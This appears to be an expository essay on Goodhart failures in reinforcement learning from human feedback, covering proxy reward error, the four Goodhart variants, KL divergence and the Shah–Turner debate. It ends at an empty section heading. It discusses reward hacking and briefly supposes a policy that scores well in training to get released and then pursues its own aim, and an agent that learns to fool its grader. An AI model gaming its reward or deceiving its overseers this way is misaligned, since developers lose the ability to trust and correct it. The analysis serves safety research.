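# Which Goodhart failures gradient-based training produces, and what limits them

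## Proxy rewards, gradient descent and the four kinds of Goodhart failure

People usually quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording came later than the original, from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy in which the economist Charles Goodhart argued that statistical patterns tend to break down when authorities use them for control.

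Developers train a machine learning model by adjusting it to raise a number, which usually stands in for something harder to specify, such as helpfulness or good reasoning. When the number is an imperfect proxy, training can raise it without improving the quality it stands for.

### A summarizer trained on human comparisons

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. They started with a model already trained to imitate human-written summaries. They then collected about 65,000 comparisons in which paid labelers chose the better of two summaries of the same post. They used these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a post and a summary and returns a single number, higher for the kind of summary labelers preferred. Finally, they used reinforcement learning (training by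 trial and score) to adjust the summarizer so that its summaries scored higher.

The true goal, V, is what the designers want. Stiennon and colleagues wanted the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and they judged quality by how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who reads only the summary. The proxy, U, is the reward model's score. The proxy error, X, is the difference between them, so U = V + X for any given summary. This equation assumes that U and V share a scale, which takes some care because comparisons fix only the differences between scores, not their zero point.

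The error X in this case tended to be higher for longer summaries, so it was not pure noise. The team had labelers make small edits that improved a summary, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, their larger reward model did so only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time.

Nobody can measure V directly. Even the labelers were standing in for the researchers, and agreed with them on 77% of a test set of comparisons (the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time). To get around this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model. They had it label 100,000 pairs of outputs, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and could then compute both U and V for any policy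 output. But their V is a model's score, and they acknowledge that their experiment doesn't cover mismatches between human labels and what people intend.

### What a training step does

The reward model and the summarizer are both neural networks: functions with a great many adjustable numbers, or parameters, written together as θ. The gradient of a quantity records how fast it changes as each parameter changes. A step of gradient descent moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers a loss L:

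θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Training the reward model is the simpler case, because the loss is fixed. For a comparison in which the labeler preferred summary A to summary B, the loss is

L = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the reward model's score and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If A and B score the same, the probability is 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and the step pushes the two scores apart. Once A leads by 2 points the loss has dropped to 0.13 and the push is about a quarter of what it was. The comparisons themselves sit in a file, and nothing about the reward model's progress alters them.

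The summarizer has no file of right answers. Researchers call it a policy, π, meaning a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt, and the objective is the average proxy score of the summaries that it generates. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the gradient of that average step by step. The key move is an identity from calculus, ∇π = π ∇log π, which turns the gradient of an average into an average that one can estimate by sampling. With x for the post and y for the summary, the result is

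∇J(θ) = E[ (U(x, y) − b) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where J is the average score, E is the average over posts and sampled summaries, and b is a baseline. In words: sample some summaries, score them, raise the log-probability of those that beat the baseline, and lower the log-probability of those that fall short. The baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because probabilities must sum to one and so the average of ∇ log π is zero. Its job is to make the estimate less noisy.

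One convenient baseline for a summary is the average score of the other summaries sampled for the same post, which *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) recommends. Suppose the policy produces four summaries that score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. The first beats the mean of the others by 1.33, so the training step makes it more likely. The second equals the mean of the others, so it contributes nothing to the update. The last two each fall 0.67 below the mean of the others and become less likely.

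Stiennon and colleagues used a more elaborate algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which stops pushing an output's probability further once it has moved far enough from its value when the batch was sampled. The plain formula still describes the training fairly well. In experiments that included the same Reddit task, Ahmadian and colleagues found that this limit applied less than 5% of the time, and that simple policy-gradient training beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate.

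V appears nowhere in the formula. Substituting V + X for U splits the step into two parts:

∇E[U] = ∇E[V] + ∇E[X]

Each gradient step is the sum of a part that makes summaries better and a part that makes the reward model's errors larger, and nothing in the step separates them. Whether a training run does good or harm depends on which part is larger along the path the policy takes.

That path matters because the gradient step acts only on outputs that the policy produces. A summary that would score very highly but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being sampled has no effect on training in practice. But each step changes the policy, and the next batch of samples comes from the changed policy.

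### Selection without training, and exhaustive search

Best-of-n sampling uses the same reward model without changing the policy's parameters. It samples n summaries of a post (16, for example) from the policy, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score.

The most extreme method is to search all possible outputs for the one with the highest score. No one can run this search, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10^225 texts of 48 tokens. It is still useful as a limiting case, because it would return the proxy's maximum even if that were a string no sensible policy would generate.

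Best-of-n stays closer to the model's original distribution than exhaustive search does. An output with a probability of one in a million will rarely turn up among a thousand samples, however high its score. Policy-gradient training falls between the two. It uses only its own samples, but a style of summary that made up one in a thousand samples at the start may make up one in ten later on, and variants of that style that were once too rare to sample then begin to appear. Researchers disagree about how close this process comes to exhaustive search.

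### The four variants

Scott Garrabrant first sorted Goodhart failures into four kinds. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) then gave each kind a simple formal model in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They describe a "regulator" who cannot act on the goal directly, so acts on a metric instead. For the summarizer, the regulator is the training team and the metric is the reward model's score.

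Regressional Goodhart arises because selecting for a high score also selects for error. In the simplest model, the proxy is the goal plus random noise. A summary with a very high score is probably good, but its error is probably also positive, so its quality will tend to be lower than its score. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a summary that scores 2 points above average will on average be 1 point above average in quality. Such noise might come from careless labeling. If a few labelers click at random and the reward model fits their clicks, some summaries might score half a point too high for reasons unrelated to their content. Keeping only the top scorers then keeps a disproportionate number of these summaries. In this model, higher-scoring summaries are still better on average, but by less than the difference in their scores. Manheim and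 Garrabrant regard the effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches unusual outputs on which the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. The proxy may be a simplification that fitted only the ordinary cases, like a straight line drawn through a short stretch of a curve. Or the relation itself may change, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can measure and the gauge starts to read low. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose human-written summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long. If longer summaries are better in this range because they cover more of the post, and the reward model has learned this, then training without the length limit could produce 300-token "summaries" that score very well but are of little use to a hurried reader. Gao and colleagues also use answer length as an example, and mention that in other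 experiments they had seen optimized policies produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with the goal but does not cause it, so increasing the feature raises the proxy without raising the goal. A teacher who alters the grades in the register raises the metric, but the pupils know no more than before. For the summarizer, suppose that informativeness makes summaries both longer and better. The reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and training then makes the summaries longer by adding words that carry no information. The extremal example also involved length, but this failure doesn't require unusual outputs, because padding is as worthless at 40 tokens as at 300.

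Manheim and Garrabrant define causal Goodhart more narrowly than Gao and colleagues do. They reserve the term for cases where the regulator intervenes and thereby changes the system. If the regulator only selects, on the basis of a mistaken causal model, they class the result as regressional or extremal. Gao and colleagues treat causal Goodhart as a generalization of the regressional kind and apply it to selection as well. Under the narrower definition, the same output could be classified differently depending on the optimization method. Best-of-n only selects from what a fixed model produces, whereas a policy-gradient step changes the model itself, which looks like an intervention. A padded summary could then count as a regressional failure if best-of-n selected it, and as a causal one if training had taught the model to pad.

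In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim describes regressional and extremal failures as mistakes of over-optimization, which caution and outside checks should help with. He considers causal failures mistakes of understanding. Caution helps less with these, because a plan to limit one's impact relies on the same faulty causal model as the action itself.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goal, who exploits the proxy or the way the regulator uses it. Sometimes the agent knows what the regulator will select for and arranges for the selection to serve the agent's goal instead. Manheim and Garrabrant link this to Campbell's law, under which a social indicator becomes more prone to corruption the more decisions depend on it. In other cases the regulator creates the incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant call these cases cobra effects, after the (possibly apocryphal)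 story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them.

Either a labeler or the policy could play this role in the summarizer's training. A labeler paid per comparison might discover that choosing the longer summary usually passes the quality checks, and stop reading the posts. A policy with some further aim might produce high-scoring summaries during training so that its developers would release it, then pursue that aim once released. Both cases involve an agent, but they have little else in common.

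### An objection to the scheme

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online forum post, points out that regressional and extremal Goodhart, and perhaps causal Goodhart, have statistical definitions, while adversarial Goodhart is defined in terms of agents. This difference makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that together they cover every case. The post largely accepts this because the phenomenon seems to defy any single formalism. Manheim replied in a comment that all multi-agent failures are also single-agent failure modes, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

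That reply suggests a sensible reading of the scheme, in which "adversarial" identifies who or what produced a failure and the other labels describe its form. A padded summary can then be both a causal and an adversarial failure.

The claim "training produces adversarial Goodhart" is ambiguous. It could mean that the trained policy's outputs cluster on the reward model's mistakes, much as they would if an opponent had chosen them. Researchers can check this by measuring U and V, without knowing what the policy is aiming at, and the ∇E[X] term explains how it could happen. It could also mean that training has turned the policy into an agent that exploits the reward model to pursue its own goals. Only this second meaning satisfies Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, and researchers cannot establish it from a graph of scores.

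Gao and colleagues take a position in between. They say adversarial Goodhart occurs when "the policy actively manipulates the proxy", without mentioning a separate goal, and they judged their own 2022 models too weak to do this. Gradient descent itself is not an adversary on any of these readings, because it is a rule for changing parameters and optimizes only the score that the designers gave it.

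*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* also questions whether the regressional kind belongs in the list. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability, and the best player will probably not be the tallest, but height does not become a worse guide because a coach selects on it. This seems right as a reading of Goodhart's original remark, which was about relationships that collapse, though the broader usage has stuck. If regressional effects count, then nearly all training on an imperfect proxy produces "a Goodhart failure", and we learn very little from that statement until we know which variant is meant.

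People also apply the labels inconsistently. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) studies models that promise to read files one at a time but may then read them in a batch, a difference that human raters could not reliably detect from the text alone. It classifies its theorem about this as a case of regressional Goodhart. Gao and colleagues classify a closely related problem, in which a proxy does not depend on features that matter, as extremal Goodhart. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, by Mateusz, is one of the attempts to revise the categories, but the four original names remain in use.

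### Measuring how hard a proxy has been pushed

Regressional and extremal effects depend on how strongly the training team optimizes, so any test of them needs a measure of optimization strength. The usual one is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the trained policy's output distribution P has moved from a reference distribution Q, normally that of the policy before reinforcement learning:

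KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The sum runs over all outputs y, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose the summarizer can give only two outputs for a post, a short summary and a long one. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the long one has a probability of 0.9. The divergence is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. If the reference policy had given the long summary a probability of 0.01, the divergence would be 3.8 nats. Making a rare output common increases the divergence far more than making a likely output likelier. The measure is also not symmetric. Swapping the two policies in the first example gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37, so the divergence is not a true distance in the mathematical sense.

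For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n. Gao and colleagues calculate it as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and about 10 nats for n = 60,000, the largest value they tried. This divergence grows very slowly with n, but reinforcement learning isn't limited in the same way. Stiennon and colleagues report samples from a policy at a KL of 250. If that figure is in nats, best-of-n would need about 10^109 samples to reach the same divergence.

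KL divergence works well for comparing runs of a single method, but poorly for comparing different methods. A policy can change in ways that add to the divergence without affecting U or V, and a small, well-aimed change can affect them a lot while adding little divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to damage it.

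The proxy score is another measure of optimization strength, and the two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against it. However, scores from different reward models need rescaling before they can be compared. The number of training steps is the easiest measure to record, but the effect of a step depends on the learning rate and batch size. In runs without an explicit KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

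More optimization is not always better, whichever measure one picks. Stiennon and colleagues found that light optimization improved their summaries, as judged by the labelers, but heavy optimization made them worse. Researchers use the term "overoptimization" for the stage at which the proxy score still rises while performance on the true goal falls.

Training a model this way raises two questions. The first is which of the four variants gradient-based training produces, given that it works from the model's own samples and never searches the whole space of outputs. The second is what limits these failures, which could be some tendency in the training algorithm itself, early stopping, or a penalty on KL divergence like the one Stiennon and colleagues included in their reward.

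## The view that training on a proxy optimizes against a grader

Some people expect training to find whatever errors the proxy contains, if it goes on long enough. They often call the source of the score a "grader", whether it is a reward model, a rule-based check or a person. They describe training as optimization against that grader, without implying hostility.

### The selection argument

Suppose the summarizer can write in two styles. The reward model gives plain summaries an average score of 1.0. It gives 1.5 to summaries that end with a reassuring line, such as "This covers everything important", though they are no more useful to a reader. At the start of training, the summarizer uses the second style 1% of the time.

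If a single parameter θ sets the probability p of the second style, through p = σ(θ), the average score is J = 1 + 0.5p and its gradient is

dJ/dθ = 0.5 p(1 − p)

This is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so on average each step makes the reassuring line more common. The push is about 0.005 when p is 1% and roughly 25 times stronger when the two styles are equally common. Training moves towards parameters that produce the line because they score higher. This doesn't require the designers to want anything other than good summaries, or the policy to represent the reward model.

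More generally, if one possible model scores higher than another by exploiting an error in the grader, supporters take the difference in score as a reason to expect training to favour it. They accept that this is not a proof, because gradient descent makes small local changes and can miss higher-scoring models. But they think that anyone who predicts the lower-scoring model needs a specific reason why training would miss the other one. They also doubt that making only small local changes offers much protection, because a language model starts as random numbers and, through such changes, acquires abilities that nothing in its starting state resembled.

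Rohin Shah defended a strong version of this view in an online exchange with Alex Turner, a fellow AI safety researcher. Turner had claimed that reducing the loss locally is very different from picking a model at random from all those with the lowest possible loss. Shah answered that picking at random seemed to him a "decent first-order approximation" of gradient descent. He allowed for exceptions, such as a loss landscape whose one global minimum sits in a narrow valley surrounded by very high loss. Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope replied that gradient descent does not reliably find minimum-loss models in practice. If Shah is right, one can roughly predict the trained summarizer's behaviour from which summaries the reward model would score highest, without following the training run.

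Turner wanted developers to instil a goal directly (making diamonds, in their running example) rather than build a system that aims for a high evaluation from a grader. A system that simply wants diamonds has no reason to fool anyone about diamonds. Shah's other argument was that the human-AI system as a whole has a Goodhart problem under either design, whatever the model's internal motives, because the goal still has to come from training. If the trainers mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the plan that produced them, the system may come to favour plans that produce pictures. The people are then trying to make the system's goal match what they value, while the system looks for outcomes that rate highly by the goal it actually has.

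This seems right. In the summarizer example, a policy that has learned to aim for thoroughness because labelers rewarded length may pad its summaries just as much as one that tracks the reward model's score. But the argument doesn't show how large the problem is. Shah accepted that a flawed grader might still be robust enough that the model could not exploit its flaws. Two formal results are more specific about what a proxy would have to be like.

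### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that changes the world to raise an incomplete proxy. It describes the world as a list of attributes, and people want more of each. The attributes compete for a shared resource, so they cannot all be high at once, and each has a minimum level. The proxy increases with the attributes it includes and does not depend on the others.

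Their example is a content recommender with four attributes whose squares can sum to at most 100. A version with two attributes fits the summarizer. With only 48 tokens, a summary can cover more of the post or include the qualifications that keep each point accurate. Let c ≥ 0 be coverage and a ≥ 0 be accuracy, with c² + a² ≤ 100. The true goal is V = c + a, but the proxy is U = c.

| Coverage c (the proxy U) | Accuracy a | True goal V |
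|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

Suppose training starts in the top row and moves down. At first the summaries improve as the proxy score rises, because coverage rises by more than accuracy falls. Above a proxy score of 7.1, the loss in accuracy outweighs the gain in coverage, and the summary with the highest proxy score is worse than the one training started from.

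Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimizing such a proxy converges to a state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level in that state. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could raise the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resource to increase an included one, so the state would not maximize the proxy.

The size of the loss depends on how low the omitted attribute can fall. In the table, accuracy stops at zero and V stops at 10. Their main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no such limit. For every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good must be compact, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level of utility, optimization ends up below that level if an omitted attribute can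 fall far enough.

For example, suppose the constraint is instead e^c + e^a ≤ 20, and accuracy can be negative when a summary misleads. When a is −5, coverage can reach 2.9954 and V is −2.0. When a is −10, coverage can reach 2.9957 and V is −7.0, so gaining the last 0.0003 of proxy score lowers true value by five points.

The result depends on two assumptions that a real training run may not meet. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume complete optimization, in which the proxy eventually approaches its highest possible value, so the choice of algorithm makes no difference. They also assume that the proxy ignores the omitted attributes, whereas a reward model fitted to human comparisons probably gives accuracy some weight, since labelers catch some errors. Giving accuracy some weight changes the two-attribute example considerably. If U = c + 0.25a, V is 12.1 at the proxy's maximum, slightly below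 its starting value of 12.4. If U = c + 0.5a, V is 13.4 at the maximum, so even complete optimization leaves the reader better off than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify a region where raising the proxy is safe. If the proxy contains the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource, and the machine lowers other attributes only when this helps the proxy, then small changes that raise the proxy also raise the true goal. In the table, coverage is the right attribute to reward until it equals accuracy. They suggest that people keep revising the proxy as the balance shifts.

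A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent with a terminal goal, which has a large reward, and an instrumental goal, which matters only as a step towards it. After reaching the terminal goal, the agent spends a very long time in an ordinary state. So if the proxy gives even a small reward for the instrumental goal, the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays there and never reaches the terminal goal. In the paper's example, staying there earns an average of one-twentieth of the terminal reward. Like the omitted-attribute theorems, this result concerns the policy that maximizes the proxy.

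### Unhackable proxies

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether a change that raises the proxy could ever lower the true reward, a question that applies even if no maximum is reached. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable", relative to a set of policies, if one policy in the set has higher expected proxy reward but lower expected true reward than another. Otherwise, the two rewards are "unhackable".

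An unhackable proxy is uninteresting if it is trivial, meaning every policy in the set gets the same value from it, or equivalent to the true reward, meaning both put the policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that these are often the only unhackable proxies. Their theorem applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and no unreachable states. If the set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are non-trivial and unhackable on those policies are also equivalent on them.

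A set of policies "contains an open set" if it includes some policy and every other policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. The set of all policies meets this condition. Summarizing text with a maximum length also fits the theorem's description of an environment, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

The condition is so demanding because a proxy can rank every output correctly and still rank policies wrongly. Suppose a post has only three possible summaries, A, B and C, with true values of 2, 1 and 0 and proxy scores of 2, 0.5 and 0. The proxy ranks the summaries correctly. But a policy that writes A 40% of the time and C 60% of the time has a higher proxy score than one that always writes B (0.8 against 0.5), and a lower true value (0.8 against 1). A policy's value is an average over what it writes, so a proxy that agrees with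 the true goal about every mixture needs the right spacing between scores as well as the right order.

Skalse and colleagues considered two restrictions on the set of policies. One keeps only the policies within some margin of the best achievable value, and the other keeps only those that are nearly deterministic. The theorem still applies under either restriction because both sets contain open sets.

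Over a finite set of policies, however, a proxy can be unhackable even if it ignores part of the true reward. Suppose a robot either cleans or skips each of three rooms, which gives eight deterministic policies, and each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because it misses some differences in true value but never reverses the order of two policies. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is truly worth twice as much.

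Skalse and colleagues claimed that every finite set with at least two policies that behave differently allows some non-trivial unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this claim by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. If they do, every non-trivial reward ranks the policies by their order along the line, in one direction or the other, so any two such rewards give either the same ranking or opposite rankings. For infinite sets that contain no open set, Skalse and colleagues found one example that allows a non-trivial unhackable proxy and one where the same construction fails.

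The result for finite sets guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists and gives no reason to think that a reward model fitted to 65,000 comparisons is one. Skalse and colleagues consider learned rewards "almost certainly hackable". Developers can sometimes get a weaker guarantee that covers very few policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that its proxy is not hackable on a set of just two, a reference policy and the policy that maximizes the proxy. This rules out a loss from switching between those two but does not cover the policies that training passes through on the way.

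*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that unhackability is too strict a standard, because only a proxy equivalent to the true reward up to scaling can meet it. Skalse and colleagues concede much of this. Their definition is symmetric, so it also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true value, most of which are harmless. A dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change without raising its dishwashing score, but no one expects training to find that policy. They also say that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked.

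### From all policies to one training run

A training run of 10,000 updates follows a single path through about 10,000 policies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe where such a path would end if optimization were complete. Skalse and colleagues show that some policy scores higher on the proxy than another but does worse on the true goal. Neither result shows that the path passes through a region where performance on the true goal falls.

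A lemma in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that if, at some policy in an open set, a direction of change raises one value and lowers another, then the two values rank some pair of policies in that set in opposite orders. Suppose a policy has two parameters, the gradient of V is (1, 0), and the gradient of the proxy U is (1, 1). A small move in the direction (−1, 2) raises U and lowers V, so the proxy is hackable. But a gradient step on U goes in the direction (1, 1), which raises both.

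For a small enough step, V falls only if the two gradients point more than 90 degrees apart. Since ∇E[U] = ∇E[V] + ∇E[X], the error term's gradient must have a component that is opposite to the true goal's gradient and larger than it. Hackability is a much weaker condition, since any difference in direction between the two gradients is enough.

People who hold the selection view can reasonably reply that nobody can say in advance which policies a run will visit. Skalse and colleagues deliberately assumed nothing about the path training takes, because researchers don't understand optimization in deep reinforcement learning well and its results vary a great deal. They cite a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel after researchers tuned its training better. It exceeded earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. A stronger optimizer may therefore make a previously safe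 proxy unsafe.

Early progress is also poor evidence of safety, as the coverage and accuracy example shows. How far real training runs go along such a path is an empirical question, and researchers have measured overoptimization in some runs.

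## The view that gradient descent does not search for the proxy's maximum

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope think the proxy's maximum is a poor guide to what training produces. A gradient step depends only on outputs the policy has already produced, so the trained model depends on which outputs the policy produced during training and in what order. If no output triggers a particular error in the grader, that error cannot influence the model, however large it is.

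### Reward as a chisel

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner gives the example of someone who goes for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which makes the decisions that led to it more likely in similar situations. Those decisions were mostly about friends, the pizza shop and the slice, and few were about reward, so the person becomes more inclined to eat pizza without coming to care about reward itself. Turner describes reward as a chisel that cuts habits into an agent. In a later essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), he adds that a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. A dog trainer may give a treat when the dog lifts its front paws, although she ultimately wants it to stand on its hind legs.

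The summarizer's training works in much the same way. An update that makes one high-scoring summary more likely also makes others more likely if the network produces them in a similar way. Turner originally claimed in his essay that reward strengthens whichever computations came before it. He corrected this a few months later because it isn't true in general, and now claims only that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In 2023 he added that the essay is about policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of their environment. PPO is one of these methods, so the essay applies to the summarizer.

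Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learning algorithm will find the best possible policy, but Turner argues that their conditions fail in practice. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of estimated values for every state and passes the value of a highly rewarding state back to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, an agent trained this way would learn to travel there and take it. Real agents do not explore every state, and one that tried every action would soon destroy itself. A bad summary would not destroy a summarizer, but a summarizer cannot try every possible text, so the same objection applies to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems.

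Turner also answers the selection argument. He agrees that training selects for high reward, but argues that a high reward does not show that the agent cares about reward. If an agent receives reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. He compares this with evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but did not produce people who pursue it. This is a good answer to the claim that trained models must want reward. It is a weaker answer to the example of the reassuring line, which becomes more common because it raises the score, whether or not the summarizer wants a high score.

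### A flaw with a probability of one in a billion

Suppose that one particular string of text makes the reward model return a score of 100, when good summaries score about 2. At the start of training, the summarizer has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing this string. A run of 10,000 updates, with 1,000 summaries in each, draws ten million samples. If the string's probability stays the same, the expected number of appearances is

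10^7 × 10^−9 = 0.01

and the chance of at least one appearance is about 1%. The other 99% of runs end exactly as they would have if the reward model had given the string a score of zero. An exhaustive search would return the string every time.

A single appearance may not be enough either. If the string appeared halfway through the run and the update doubled its probability, the expected number of further appearances would be only 0.01. The update would have to raise the probability about 200-fold for the summarizer to be expected to write the string once more. A score of 100 produces a very large update, so an increase of that size is possible under the plain formula, but PPO's limit on each update makes it less likely.

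This calculation assumes that the string's probability hardly changes until the summarizer first writes it. That is reasonable for an arbitrary string that has little in common with anything else the reward model scores highly, but much less so for a flaw that the policy can approach in stages.

Suppose instead that the flaw is a summary with three stock phrases, each of which appears independently in one summary in a thousand. All three appear together in one summary in a billion, so this flaw is exactly as rare as the string. As with the reassuring line, let a single parameter θ set each phrase's probability through p = σ(θ), and let the learning rate be 1. The outcome depends on how the reward model assigns points.

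| | 0.5 points for each phrase | 1.5 points, but only for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Initial gradient for each parameter | 0.0005 | 0.0000000015 |
| Probability of each phrase after 2,000 updates | about 10% | 0.1% |
| Probability of all three together | about 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |

Both reward models give 1.5 points for all three phrases together. With the first, the summarizer writes each phrase about once in every batch of 1,000 summaries from the start, and each appearance makes the phrase slightly more common. After 2,000 updates, about one summary per batch contains all three phrases. Fewer than 30 updates later, each phrase appears in half of all summaries. With the second reward model, the gradient is so small that 10,000 updates leave the phrases' probabilities practically unchanged.

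Turner and Pope are right that training does not reinforce a flaw the policy never samples. But whether the policy comes to sample a flaw depends both on how rare the flaw is at the start and on whether the reward model gives extra points to outputs partway towards it.

*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) describes the same process as "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it explores first. This supports Turner and Pope's emphasis on the path, but it also means that a model can learn the wrong strategy because it explored that strategy early. Testing the reward model beforehand may not help much, because a test on the starting policy's summaries would almost never include one with all three phrases. Fluri et al. (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove more generally that for any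 fixed level of test error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can pass the test and still lead to a poor policy.

### Agents that aim for high evaluations

Turner thinks graders are unreliable. He is 95% confident that any objective of this kind will give some inputs high scores for reasons unrelated to what people meant to grade. He thinks the danger comes mainly from building an agent that looks for those inputs.

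He imagines a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. At first the two versions behave alike. But suppose she has a crush on the gym teacher, which makes her rate any plan that involves the teacher slightly too highly. The boy who cares about her evaluations starts to spend more time near the gym. As he becomes more intelligent, he studies how she judges things and eventually finds an argument or a string of symbols that would make her give any plan top marks. The boy who cares about hard work can also make mistakes, and someone else could fool him, but he has no reason to look for ways to fool his mother or himself.

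Turner calls the boy who wants high marks a grader-optimizer. The term describes what a trained agent wants, not whether its training used grades. If a trainer gives an agent a point each time it touches a diamond, the agent may come to want diamonds rather than points. Comparing plans doesn't make an agent a grader-optimizer either. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun is still trying to have fun.

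Policy-gradient training would almost certainly miss the one-in-a-billion string, because it learns only from samples. But a model whose goal was a high score, and which understood the reward model well enough, could work out the string and write it on the first attempt. A limited number of training samples would offer much less protection in that case, because the model's chance of finding the flaw would depend on its reasoning ability.

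The distinction is less helpful for predicting what an ordinary summarizer will do. A policy can learn to write the three stock phrases without aiming for a high score from the reward model, because the updates alone are enough to make the phrases common. Turner's argument is a reason not to build agents that aim for high evaluations, but it does not show that training with evaluations is safe.

### The exchange with Shah

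Turner had sketched, in code, an agent that wants diamonds. It proposes changes to its plan, predicts how many diamonds would result, and keeps the changes that increase that number. Rohin Shah asked why this agent didn't count as a grader-optimizer, since the loop's only purpose seemed to be making the diamond count high.

Turner answered that one could just as well claim that gradient descent has low loss as its "main terminal motivation", because every step is in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Shah thought that claim was more or less right and Turner did not, which led to their disagreement about whether gradient descent resembles picking at random among the models with the lowest loss.

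Turner and Pope offered knowledge distillation as a counterexample to that comparison. Turner argued more broadly that people should not summarize a system as "trying to make evaluations come out high", because a closer look at how it learns can change the conclusion.

In his example, an agent that has received reward for making diamonds will have learned to make plans about diamonds, while one that has received reward for making a grader's output high will have learned to make plans about the grader, such as studying how it works. Developers can't combine the part that generates plans in one agent with the part that judges them in another, because each agent's history has shaped both parts together.

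Shah did not really disagree with any of this, but he didn't see why it mattered. He thought Turner kept pointing to details that the simple argument left out, without explaining how they changed the conclusion. If an agent's history of reward makes it safe, the argument for safety has to describe that history and explain how the developers would bring it about. Shah asked what would prevent training from producing an "almost-value-child", who values doing challenging things. Such a child might enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades.

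Turner also guessed that Shah would consider both designs hard, and the grader-optimizer somewhat harder to make safe. Turner himself thought the grader-optimizer was much harder, both to build as intended and to get good results from. If he guessed Shah's view correctly, they disagreed mostly about how much harder the grader-optimizer was.

Shah likens the view that training optimizes a network for reward to Newtonian mechanics, and Turner's account, which describes training as a sequence of separate updates, to quantum mechanics. Turner's account is more accurate but harder to reason with. Shah accepts that the simpler view is an approximation, and thinks people who use it should be well aware of where it is inaccurate.

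The one-in-a-billion examples partly answer Shah's question about which conclusions change. If the policy can reach a flaw only in one improbable leap, the simpler view predicts that training will find it, while Turner's account predicts that it almost certainly won't. The two accounts make the same prediction if the flaw is already common, or if the policy can approach it through outputs that also score well.

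### What knowledge distillation proves

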